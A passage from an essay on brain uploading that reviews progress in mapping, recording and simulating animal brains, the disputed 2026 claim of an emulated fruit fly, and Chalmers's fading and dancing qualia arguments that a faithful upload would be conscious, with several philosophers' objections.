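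They also point out that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. There could be a century's worth of progress with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This is a good reply to doubts that technology as a whole will speed up, but brain emulation could still be one of the slow fields.

Their other replies apply more directly to neuroscience. AI researchers could re-examine old data, spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best experiments, and direct people, and later robots, to carry them out. They could also replace some experiments with simulations. Simulations would help with proteins or single cells, but one good enough to replace experiments on a whole brain would already be the emulation researchers were trying to build.

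Amodei adds what I take to be the better reason for optimism to the same side of the argument.

He thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living systems or intervene in them. One example is optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. A few people make most of these discoveries, often years after they became possible, which suggests that ingenuity is scarcer than equipment. If so, machines might invent a way around a bottleneck.

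### What neuroscientists have mapped, recorded and simulated

Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three parts: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring after death, and building a model that fits both. A map of every neuron and its connections is called a connectome. The table shows the state of each part in the animals they cover. Some figures for mice and humans come from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, a member of the group.

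| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten connectomes | About half the neurons at once | Crawling towards a chemical, with 136 neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still under correction | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Single circuits and behaviours |
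| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Whole brain up to 28 times a second, without separating every cell | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tiny regions, in patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

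Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal. The fish recordings come closest in coverage, but they take only one picture a second and so miss most of what a fast neuron does. A newer technique that measures voltage directly can take over 200 pictures a second, but has so far covered only about a third of one fish's brain.

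The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly one part in 1.4 million of the whole brain, and have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 neurons in that sample. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, although the best compression methods might reduce that about a hundredfold.

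Computing power looks like less of an obstacle, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, simulating the whole brain would take up to about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Roughly 4,500 to 9,000 graphics chips with 288 gigabytes each would hold that much. Moving data between the chips would be harder than the arithmetic.

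Researchers at Fudan University have run a model of this size on 14,000 such processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They worked out the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, although MRI is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. So computers can already simulate 86 billion crude neurons, but nobody knows how to make them behave like those of a particular person.

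### Why a wiring diagram isn't enough

Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Let x and y be their levels of activity. Each influences the other, and each falls quiet if nothing keeps it going:

dx/dt = −x + ay,  dy/dt = −y + bx.

A wiring diagram shows that two neurons connect to each other but doesn't give the strengths of the connections, a and b, so circuits with the same diagram can behave differently. If a and b are both 0.5, any activity dies away. If both are 2, each neuron increases the other's activity until something in the cells limits it. If both are −2, each suppresses the other, and the one that starts out more active stays active. If a is 2 and b is −2, activity swings back and forth between them as it fades.

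Real connectomes offer some clues to the missing numbers. A connection with many synapses is usually stronger, and software can often guess from images which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used these clues to model the fly's whole brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming.

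Vishwanathan and colleagues built a smaller fish model from about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other larvae. So wiring seems to determine much of the activity along short routes from a sense organ to a muscle.

Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing its neurons by hand with coloured pens. A volunteer project called OpenWorm began trying to simulate the animal in 2011 but has produced only basic crawling. In 2024 a model called BAAIWorm linked 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that zigzags towards a chemical. Its builders could check only five of those neurons against direct electrical recordings. The wiring diagram didn't give the strengths of the synapses, so they then adjusted these until the network's activity looked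 right.

Part of the explanation is that many of the worm's signals travel outside its wiring. Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. No simulation yet includes these chemicals.

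Someone could ignore the mechanism and train a neural network to predict the activity directly. Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions held up for about 20 seconds. If more data kept improving the results at the same rate, predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

This record only partly supports the bottleneck argument. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress on poor recording technology and uncoordinated funding, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One group has proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which it thinks would take thousands of hours of experiments. Machines directing automated laboratories could do that quickly. Having the wiring and some clever people was not enough to emulate the worm, but the missing measurements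 may still be obtainable.

Besides the difference in size, uploading a person would be harder than uploading a worm because the upload would have to preserve what is particular to one individual. Scientists can combine data from thousands of worms because worms are so alike, although up to half of the synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. What makes someone the person they are presumably lies in differences of this kind, so an average of other people's brains can't supply it. Physical limits may also prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how structure determines activity, and then applying this to maps of larger brains. Machine learning is good at finding such rules from examples, but the approach will work only if the structure of a dead brain contains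 the necessary information.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating banana slices. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a brain model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation group, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

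Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of published parts, chiefly Shiu's brain model, a model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model and reads the response from only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Those few control direction and speed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and they call the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly changes what the fly does. The model leaves out hunger, hormones and most learning.

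Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington answered within weeks with *The digital sphinx* (2026). They attached a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, and trained a second network to turn the first one's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. Since the connectome of a legless worm could produce this result, realistic walking can't be evidence that the model controlling the body resembles a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made the same point about Eon in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He thought that almost any random network connected to that body in that way might produce a walking fly.

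The sphinx also has weaknesses. Brunton's team suggested that a random network would have done as well as the worm's, but they didn't test one, and an eLife reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer noted that crawling and walking both depend on rhythm. The worm's circuits may have supplied a real rhythm for the training to use. If so, the result isn't entirely meaningless, and the method might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic.

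Eon's case is also a little stronger than the comparison suggests, because Shiu's brain model had matched some recordings from real flies before anyone gave it a body. But that evidence concerns feeding and grooming circuits, and the video added little to it. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and helped to write the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The company has a partial emulation of some of the fly's brain inside a simulation of its behaviour, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between emulation and simulation.

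### How much detail an emulation needs

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated. The coarsest three treat the brain as a set of functional modules, as connected regions, or as populations of neurons with average rates of activity. Level 4 includes individual neurons that spike and synapses whose strengths can change. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each part of a cell, including its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane). Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. The remaining levels go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum effects. Most specialists at their 2007 workshop expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere from level 4 to level 6.

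Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second at level 4 and 10^22, ten thousand times as many, at the more detailed level 5. A more detailed model also needs more measurements, and electron microscopy, the usual method of mapping synapses, gives very little information about ion channels or the receptors that respond to chemical signals.

Shiu's fly model is close to level 4, except that its synapses don't change, and its success suggests that this level is enough for some reflexes. Amodei expects that most interesting questions about how circuits compute can be answered without the details of how individual neurons communicate. He may be right, but someone can understand how brains in general store memories while leaving out the details that distinguish one person's memories from another's.

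The worm suggests that a more detailed level, further down the list, is needed. Many of its neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of spiking, so a level 4 model doesn't describe them properly. BAAIWorm works at about level 5. It models 14 types of ion channel and divides each cell into small compartments. The drifting chemicals that Randi's group detected belong at level 6, and some of them act within seconds, which is too fast to treat as a slow background change.

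On present evidence, level 5 with the main chemical signals from level 6 is the most sensible target for a faithful copy, but the evidence is not strong. Worms rely unusually heavily on chemical signals, and the success of a detailed model doesn't show that a simpler one would have failed. Nobody has shown whether a brain model needs the levels below 6. Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the matter by collecting every kind of data from the same small animals and finding out which kinds a good model can leave out. This laboratory work is slow, though much of it could run in parallel.

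### Tracing neurons, where AI has already helped

AI has already made it much cheaper to trace neurons from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, thanks to faster microscopes as well as AI.

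In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons's later estimate, in the Asimov Press essay, is about five years and $100 million.

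He attributes the fall to three advances, only one of which is AI. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its connections. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, which makes the neurons easier to follow. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

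The Wellcome figures show why all three mattered. Proofreading made up more than 95 per cent of the estimated cost, so AI that made it free would have saved billions. The project would still have needed at least $200 million and five years of imaging, which only new microscopy or more microscopes, not better tracing, could have reduced. This pattern follows from the bottleneck argument, but it also supports Amodei's answer to it, because people did find new ways to take the pictures.

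Both prices are estimates, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest piece finished so far is a cubic millimetre, and current projects aim for ten, which is 2 or 3 per cent of the brain. At PATHFINDER's speed, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take over seven million hours, or about 170 systems running day and night for five years. That is feasible for machines. If each hour needed a paid human proofreader, the entire $100 million would cover about $13 an hour and leave nothing for imaging. The new estimate therefore depends on the coloured labels and the software removing nearly all the human work.

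The $100 million also covers only the map, not recordings of the mouse's brain while it was alive, the electrical properties of its cells, or a working model. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, and researchers need them to learn how one determines the other.

A price for mice also doesn't carry over easily to people. Schons's figure works out at about $1.40 a neuron, or around $120 billion for a human brain. If cost depends on volume instead, the total would be $200 billion to $300 billion. A rich government could afford that once, but the price would have to fall by several more factors of ten for uploading to become an ordinary service.

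Schons used to find brain emulation absurd, but he now thinks it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, "likely in the next few decades". He expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years. His forecast depends on continued advances and very large investment, but not on an intelligence explosion. It is compatible with Amodei's forecast, since uploading could take longer than five to ten years and still arrive within a few decades.

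A human brain running on a computer might still not be a faithful copy of any particular person's. If scans of dead tissue contain everything that matters about a person, the remaining work is mostly imaging, tracing and learning the rules that link structure to activity. An intelligence explosion that extended to laboratory instruments could speed up all of it. If the scans don't contain everything that matters, somebody would have to record the living brain in far more detail than seems possible from outside. Nanotransfer would do that by putting a device at every neuron, but nobody has built such a device.

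## The argument that a faithful upload would be conscious

Nanotransfer may never be practical, but philosophers use it as a thought experiment in the main argument that an upload would be conscious. They suppose that artificial parts replace a person's neurons one by one, each doing exactly what its neuron did, and ask what would happen to the person's experiences during the process.

Nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but Chalmers argues that the same is true of brains. He knows of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would allow only one of them to support experience, and he thinks people should assume by default that both can. This won't persuade anyone who already believes that consciousness is essentially biological. An earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), gives two arguments that might persuade them. Qualia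 are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a ripe tomato or the throb of a headache.

### What organisational invariance says

Both arguments defend the principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality.

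A functional organisation is an abstract pattern of cause and effect. To specify one, you state how many components there are, which states each can be in, how each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on any input, and how those present states determine the output. These are the rules in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, except that the system's state is divided among its components. The rules do not specify what the components physically are.

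Two switches, A and B, change at each tick of a clock. A moves to B's previous position, and B moves to the opposite of A's previous position. If both start on, the pair goes to on–off, then off–off, then off–on, and back to the start. Two transistors could follow the same rules, and so could two people raising and lowering flags. All three pairs would be functional isomorphs, provided they were at the same point in the cycle. Chalmers adds this condition because a sleeping twin might share his organisation in a looser sense but wouldn't share his experiences.

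The phrase "fine enough" matters because everything is organised at many levels. A brain described as two hemispheres has only two components, and many other things share its organisation at that level. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine what the system can do and is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. If glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, also do some of the processing, they count as components too.

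Read literally, this requirement could be met by describing a brain as a single component with an astronomical number of states, since that description would also determine its behaviour. But Chalmers imagines replacing each part of a brain with a matching part, so his arguments support the principle only where the parts correspond. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* argues that a system's inner workings needn't resemble a brain's at all for it to be conscious, as long as it has a comparable input-output architecture. The argument that a faithful upload would be conscious doesn't need a principle this broad, because the upload copies the brain's inner workings as well.

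Many properties are not organisationally invariant. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, however good the program. Computing is different, because a computer simulated on another computer really does compute. The rainstorm example shows only that some properties don't survive simulation, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a simulated mind couldn't be conscious. It remains to be shown whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing.

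The principle is also conditional. It applies to any possible functional isomorph of a brain, but it doesn't imply that a nonbiological one is possible. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that someone could accept the principle and still believe that only neurons and similar cells can do what neurons do. If so, no program would have a brain's organisation, and we couldn't use the principle to tell whether any program was conscious. Nor could we use it for a model that leaves out something important, such as the drifting chemical signals in the worm.

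Strictly, the principle doesn't cover approximate copies either, and any real upload would be approximate. A person's experiences presumably don't change character with every random fluctuation in the brain, so an upload that differed from the brain by no more than those fluctuations should preserve them, though this is a further assumption beyond the principle.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

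If the principle is false because silicon can't support experience, then a robot could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person, Dave, but no experiences. Chalmers imagines a series of cases leading from Dave to the robot.

In the first case, a chip replaces one neuron. Small converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's output into signals that neighbouring cells can use. In the second case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a digital link between them makes some of the converters unnecessary. The region of chips then grows until no neurons are left, and along the way biochemical signals remain only at its edge. Each chip has the same effects as the neuron it replaced, so everyone in the series behaves as Dave would.

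Dave is watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the crowd is shouting, and he has a headache. Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Experience must stop somewhere between Dave and Robot, either at a single step or by fading over many.

Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that consciousness would stop suddenly as neurons are replaced with chips. One neuron out of 86 billion would determine whether someone had a rich field of experience or none, and a surgeon could switch the whole field on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. Any threshold, whether 25 per cent or 50, would be arbitrary. If replacing some component ended consciousness, the surgeon could replace it in ten stages, find which stage was responsible, and then divide that stage again. Eventually, either experience would fade over several stages or replacing a few molecules would end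 it entirely. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

Blinking in and out of consciousness may not be so strange by itself. Mogensen notes that, on one serious hypothesis, ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

In 2024 the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez tried to make a sudden stop respectable with an equation. H is the vividness of someone's experience and L depends on the number of active neurons:

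dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

While L is above −¼, vividness (H) can settle at a steady level of √((1 + √(1 + 4L))/2). That level is 1 when L is 0 and about 0.71 when L reaches −¼. If L drops any further, the steady level disappears and H falls to zero, so losing one more neuron could end an experience that was still fairly vivid. Mogensen objects that no reason has been given to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and that the equation alone doesn't tell us whether it would do so quickly. Chalmers anticipated this sort of case in 1995 and counted it as fading.

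Fading has a different problem. Joe, who is somewhere in the middle of the series, has lost part of his experience. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees pale pink, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to him. He hears a distant rumble and feels only a twinge in his head. But Joe has the same functional organisation as Dave, so he praises the brilliant uniforms, complains about the noise and asks for an aspirin. If beliefs depend on how a system functions, he also believes that the uniforms look bright, the noise is loud and his head hurts.

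Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a conscious, rational person could be so wrong about what they were experiencing. People who aren't distracted or irrational can generally judge their own experience fairly well. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, but their thinking and behaviour change with it, and a drowsy person doesn't usually claim to be wide awake. Joe's experience fades while everything else stays the same. Chalmers concludes that experience wouldn't fade at all, so Robot is conscious.

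John Searle described a more frightening version, in which the patient knows that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient isn't deceived about his experience. However, Chalmers answers that he would need new beliefs and a new feeling of horror, and nothing in the brain would account for them. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are having the new thoughts. The story would make sense only if the mind could change independently of the brain's workings.

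If the fading argument succeeds, Robot has experiences about as rich as Dave's. It doesn't follow that red looks the same to both of them.

Robot still has one chip for each neuron, whereas most proposals for uploading end with a program on an ordinary computer. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a version closer to these proposals. In this version, tiny robots sit at the neurons but only relay signals to and from a simulation elsewhere. As more neurons move into the simulation, the connections between them move there too. Functionalism implies that consciousness persists throughout, while the view of Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, which ties consciousness to integrated information, implies that it gradually fades.

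Chalmers accepts that his reasoning extends to stranger systems. Each neuron could be replaced by a person with a radio link who does its job. Fewer and fewer people could then share the work, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single worker ran the whole system from those records. He thinks the system would be conscious, though the worker wouldn't share its experiences. Ned Block used a similar case, in which the population of China is organised like a brain, as an objection to functionalism. Chalmers replies that it is just as odd for 100 billion cells to produce a mind, yet they do. This is a fair reply, but readers still have a reason to reject the argument if they are more confident that written records can't help to produce conscious experience than that Joe is impossible.

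### A switch between two circuits

The fading argument can't rule out a silicon copy of Dave that sees blue where he sees red. The cases between them could have intermediate colours, and everyone in the series could still be right about which distinctions they saw and how vivid their colours were. Philosophers call this possibility inverted qualia, and Chalmers uses his second argument to exclude it.

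Suppose Dave and his silicon copy do differ in this way, and the series is divided into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. At least one step must change the colour enough that a person who saw both colours would notice, because ten unnoticeable changes wouldn't turn red into blue. For simplicity, suppose a single step changes red to blue. Surgeons build the silicon circuit that replaces neurons at that step and install it in Dave's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the silicon circuit in control.

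Dave looks at an apple and sees red. Someone flips the switch, and he sees blue. As they flip it back and forth, the colours "dance" before his eyes, but Dave doesn't notice anything. The two circuits do the same job, so his brain carries on exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He isn't startled or even briefly distracted, and he can't judge that the apple has changed colour.

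Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case, because the change is dramatic and Dave is giving the apple his full attention. If it were possible, he adds, it might be happening to all of us, since the molecules in our brains change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. We assume that our colours aren't dancing only because we think we would notice. Someone could in principle perform the experiment, but we already know that Dave would say the apple stayed red and become more confident that organisation determines experience.

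The dancing argument, if it works, shows that an isomorph has the same experiences as the original, which is more than the fading argument shows. It also counts against unconscious isomorphs, because if they were possible, flipping a switch could make experience go from vivid to dim and back without the subject noticing. In 1995 Chalmers thought it was the stronger of his two arguments even against unconscious isomorphs, but as Mogensen points out, he now puts more weight on the fading argument.

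Chalmers admits some gaps in the argument. A circuit that runs much faster than the rest of the brain can't simply replace part of it, so the argument doesn't rule out that speed alone changes how things look. It also doesn't show whether experience depends on a system's past, because both circuits end up in the same head with the same history. These gaps matter for uploading because an upload might run at many times human speed, and a scan-and-copy upload would have a different physical history from the original brain. But Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to invert colours when nothing else could, and strange for the distant past to affect experience except through the traces it left in the brain.

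The argument also might not rule out very slight differences in experience. Replacing the brain in ten steps could change dark red to a slightly darker red without any one step being noticeable. Replacing more of the brain at each step would make smaller differences noticeable, but switching half of Dave's brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers suggests that colour experience may depend on a small area of the brain, in which case one small replacement would be enough. Otherwise, he is willing to accept differences too slight to matter.

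### A law of nature

Both arguments are meant to show that the laws of nature rule out an unconscious isomorph, much as they rule out a stone that falls upwards. Chalmers gives two reasons for not claiming that such an isomorph is also inconceivable. Fading and dancing qualia are implausible but don't seem self-contradictory, and both arguments start from the fact that a biological brain is conscious, which we know from experience and can't prove by logic.

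For this reason a property dualist can accept the principle. Property dualists believe that conscious experience is a further feature of the world that physical facts don't logically guarantee, but they can hold that laws of nature connect the two. Organisational invariance would be such a law. Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism, on which the right organisation always brings experience with it, although experience may be something more than organisation. Physicalists can accept the principle too. Replying to Daniel Dennett, who denies that physical facts leave anything about consciousness unexplained, Chalmers said that the replacement argument doesn't bear on their dispute. He said it shows at most that the explanatory gap is no wider for silicon than for neurons.

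The distinction also separates an unconscious upload from a philosophical zombie. A zombie is a complete physical duplicate of a conscious person but has no experiences. Richard Brown argued that if consciousness requires biology, a perfect simulation of a brain would be a zombie. Chalmers replied that the simulation would duplicate only the brain's functions, because it would be made of silicon rather than neurons. So one can doubt that uploads would be conscious without believing that zombies are possible.

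John Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a physical duplicate who, once in its life, has the qualia of intense pleasure while complaining of pain, and notices nothing odd. Chalmers can accept that such a being is logically possible. People deciding whether to upload need to know what would happen under the actual laws of nature, so a natural law would be as useful to them as a logical truth. But they need evidence that the law holds, and its opponents think Chalmers has assumed too much about how well people know their own experiences.

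### Whether people would have to notice

Both arguments assume that a rational person can judge their own experience fairly accurately. Anyone who says Robot is unconscious already accepts that judgements about experience can fail to match it, since on that view Robot describes a noisy game but hears nothing. Chalmers thinks Joe's case is different because Joe is conscious and wrong about nearly everything he experiences, whereas in Robot there is nobody to be mistaken. But all the evidence that conscious beings judge their experiences well comes from beings with biological brains. An opponent can reply that accurate judgement depends on biology as well as organisation, so we should expect it to fail as the neurons disappear. Chalmers would then ask why a change to silicon should matter when a change of molecules within a neuron doesn't. Someone who thinks consciousness is a biological process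 would naturally draw the line at living tissue.

Some real people are badly wrong about their own experiences. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and that they invent explanations to preserve the belief, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation and has no psychiatric disorder. Block (2023) objects that Joe is not healthy, because his ability to examine his own experience has failed completely. Chalmers calls him healthy because he functions exactly as Dave does, which assumes that only function counts. Mogensen sympathises with the objection but suspects that someone could repair the argument, because something about Joe is plainly bizarre.

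Anton syndrome shows that massive error is possible, but Joe's error would also have to have no effect on his reasoning or behaviour, and the syndrome doesn't show that this can happen. It therefore weakens the argument without refuting it.

Victor Lamme's theory of healthy vision may be more damaging. Lamme holds that activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience, even if it doesn't reach the systems that people use to report what they see. If Lamme is right, a healthy person could have experiences that they couldn't accurately report, and Joe would be less strange.

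Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, applied a similar thought to the switch. He wrote that if the signals from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. A commenter sided with Chalmers, correctly pointing out that he never claimed such a change was a logical contradiction. But Schwitzgebel was arguing that missing the change wouldn't even be very surprising. A system for detecting change can respond only to differences that reach it, and Chalmers's set-up prevents any from doing so.

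*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) takes the opposite side. It considers replacing a region of the brain with a computer circuit that can't be conscious, so that some qualia vanish while the brain works as before. According to the paper, this seems contradictory, because people know whether they are deciding based on something they consciously feel or on a hunch they can't explain. Accepting that the circuit supports experience would avoid the contradiction. But the paper also argues that consciousness has physical effects. If it does, an unconscious circuit might be unable to do the job of the region it replaces. If it couldn't, there would be no functional isomorph, and organisational invariance wouldn't apply.

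### The objection that nobody sees the colours dance

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, grant Chalmers nearly everything. They accept his dualism for the sake of argument, and agree that it would be very implausible for one person to see red and blue alternate and report no change. They deny that anybody in the story does see this.

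They call the patient Bob and replace his whole visual cortex. With the original cortex connected, the complete system is CarboBob, who sees a red apple. With the silicon cortex connected, it is SiliBob, who sees a blue one. Flipping the switch changes which system is connected to Bob's body, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences the change. They say Chalmers wrongly infers that it does from the difference between the two experiences. If you see red and your neighbour sees blue, it doesn't follow that either of you has seen a colour change.

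They then argue that neither system would notice a change. To notice one, you have to remember how things looked before. On Chalmers's own view, an experience isn't a physical object that the brain could store, so remembering a colour must mean producing the experience again. If remembering uses some of the same machinery as seeing, it uses whichever cortex is connected at the time. SiliBob therefore sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, while CarboBob sees and remembers it as red.

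They support this with a variation in which flipping the switch instantly destroys the whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be in the same physical state even if its predecessor had never existed, so it can't contain a special awareness that the colours have just changed.

A weakness of the variation is that it replaces the whole brain, whereas Chalmers limits his switch to about a tenth of the brain because a larger replacement might create a new person. Van Heuveln and colleagues maintain that this doesn't affect the reasoning. They also warn against relying on a count of persons, so their case depends mainly on the argument from memory.

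That argument is persuasive when the two colours are minutes apart. It is less persuasive for a flickering light, because someone staring at one may not have to recall the previous colour to see the flicker. Even so, the argument offers an explanation of why Dave might not notice, and the more natural that explanation seems, the less absurd his situation becomes. Chalmers's worry that everyone's colours may already be dancing still stands, but it is a sceptical worry and doesn't prove that this can't happen.

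The fading argument is less vulnerable to this objection. Joe can be wrong about his present experience without comparing it to an earlier one. He says he can see several shades of red at once, although they all look alike to him, and remembering the past differently wouldn't make his claim true.

### Partly replaced brains and vague boundaries

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents gradual replacement as a common challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, in the form of a simple induction. Replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so the person stays conscious, and repeating this until no neurons are left therefore produces a conscious silicon brain. This version of the argument fails because the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. Chalmers's own argument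 avoids this fault because he allows that consciousness might fade gradually and rejects that possibility for a separate reason. A property dualist can also accept his conclusion, so it doesn't threaten every non-physicalist theory.

But the comparison with heaps suggests another reply, which Mogensen develops in detail. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across his whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some stage there may be no fact about whether a bronze statue is on the pedestal, though the statue never becomes a statue of someone else.

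On this account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, such as a dim one. Suppose people could reasonably set the minimum share of living neurons for a brain anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. With 90 per cent living neurons, Dave's pattern counts as brain activity wherever they set the minimum, so Joe definitely has the vivid experience. With 50 per cent, the pattern counts on half the ways of setting it, so the claim that he has the experience is neither true nor false, or on some theories half true. With 10 per cent, he definitely experiences nothing. Nobody is definitely conscious and wrong about how vivid things look at any stage, and there is no particular neuron whose loss definitely ends the experience.

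Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe's experience might be just like Dave's but that there would be less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen shows that this can't defeat the argument by itself. If only the quantity falls and the quality never changes, Robot is still conscious. If the quality lasts until the final step and then vanishes, this is another case of sudden disappearance.

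Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their view, a single neuron separates brains from non-brains, and Mogensen's account again implies that experience stops suddenly. He tries to make this less alarming by comparing Joe's experience to a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks, written over and over with less pressure each time. The writing gets fainter but still describes the socks as bright yellow, until there is no sentence left. Joe's experience might weaken in the same way while still representing the uniforms as bright. People normally learn what their experience is like by attending to what it represents, so it wouldn't be very strange if Joe failed to notice the change.

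For either version to work, Mogensen also has to assume that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a larger pattern that is conscious. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that process vision first. If hearing and touch depended only on their own neurons, Joe would then hear the crowd and feel his headache but be blind without knowing it, and Chalmers's objection to fading would return. Under Mogensen's assumption, Joe would instead keep all of Dave's experience, lose all of it, or be in an indeterminate state, because the visual chips still contribute information to the larger pattern. Blindness from brain damage is different because the pattern lacks visual information.

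This assumption, called holism, is controversial, but Chalmers has defended a version of it. Someone who rejects it because they think, like Lamme, that local activity can be conscious by itself has reason to doubt that people always have accurate access to their experience. Mogensen allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism. He must also accept either borderline cases of consciousness or hidden boundaries, and Chalmers finds borderline consciousness hard to believe in. Mogensen points out that evolution led from single cells to humans by small steps, which makes a sharp line in nature also seem unlikely.

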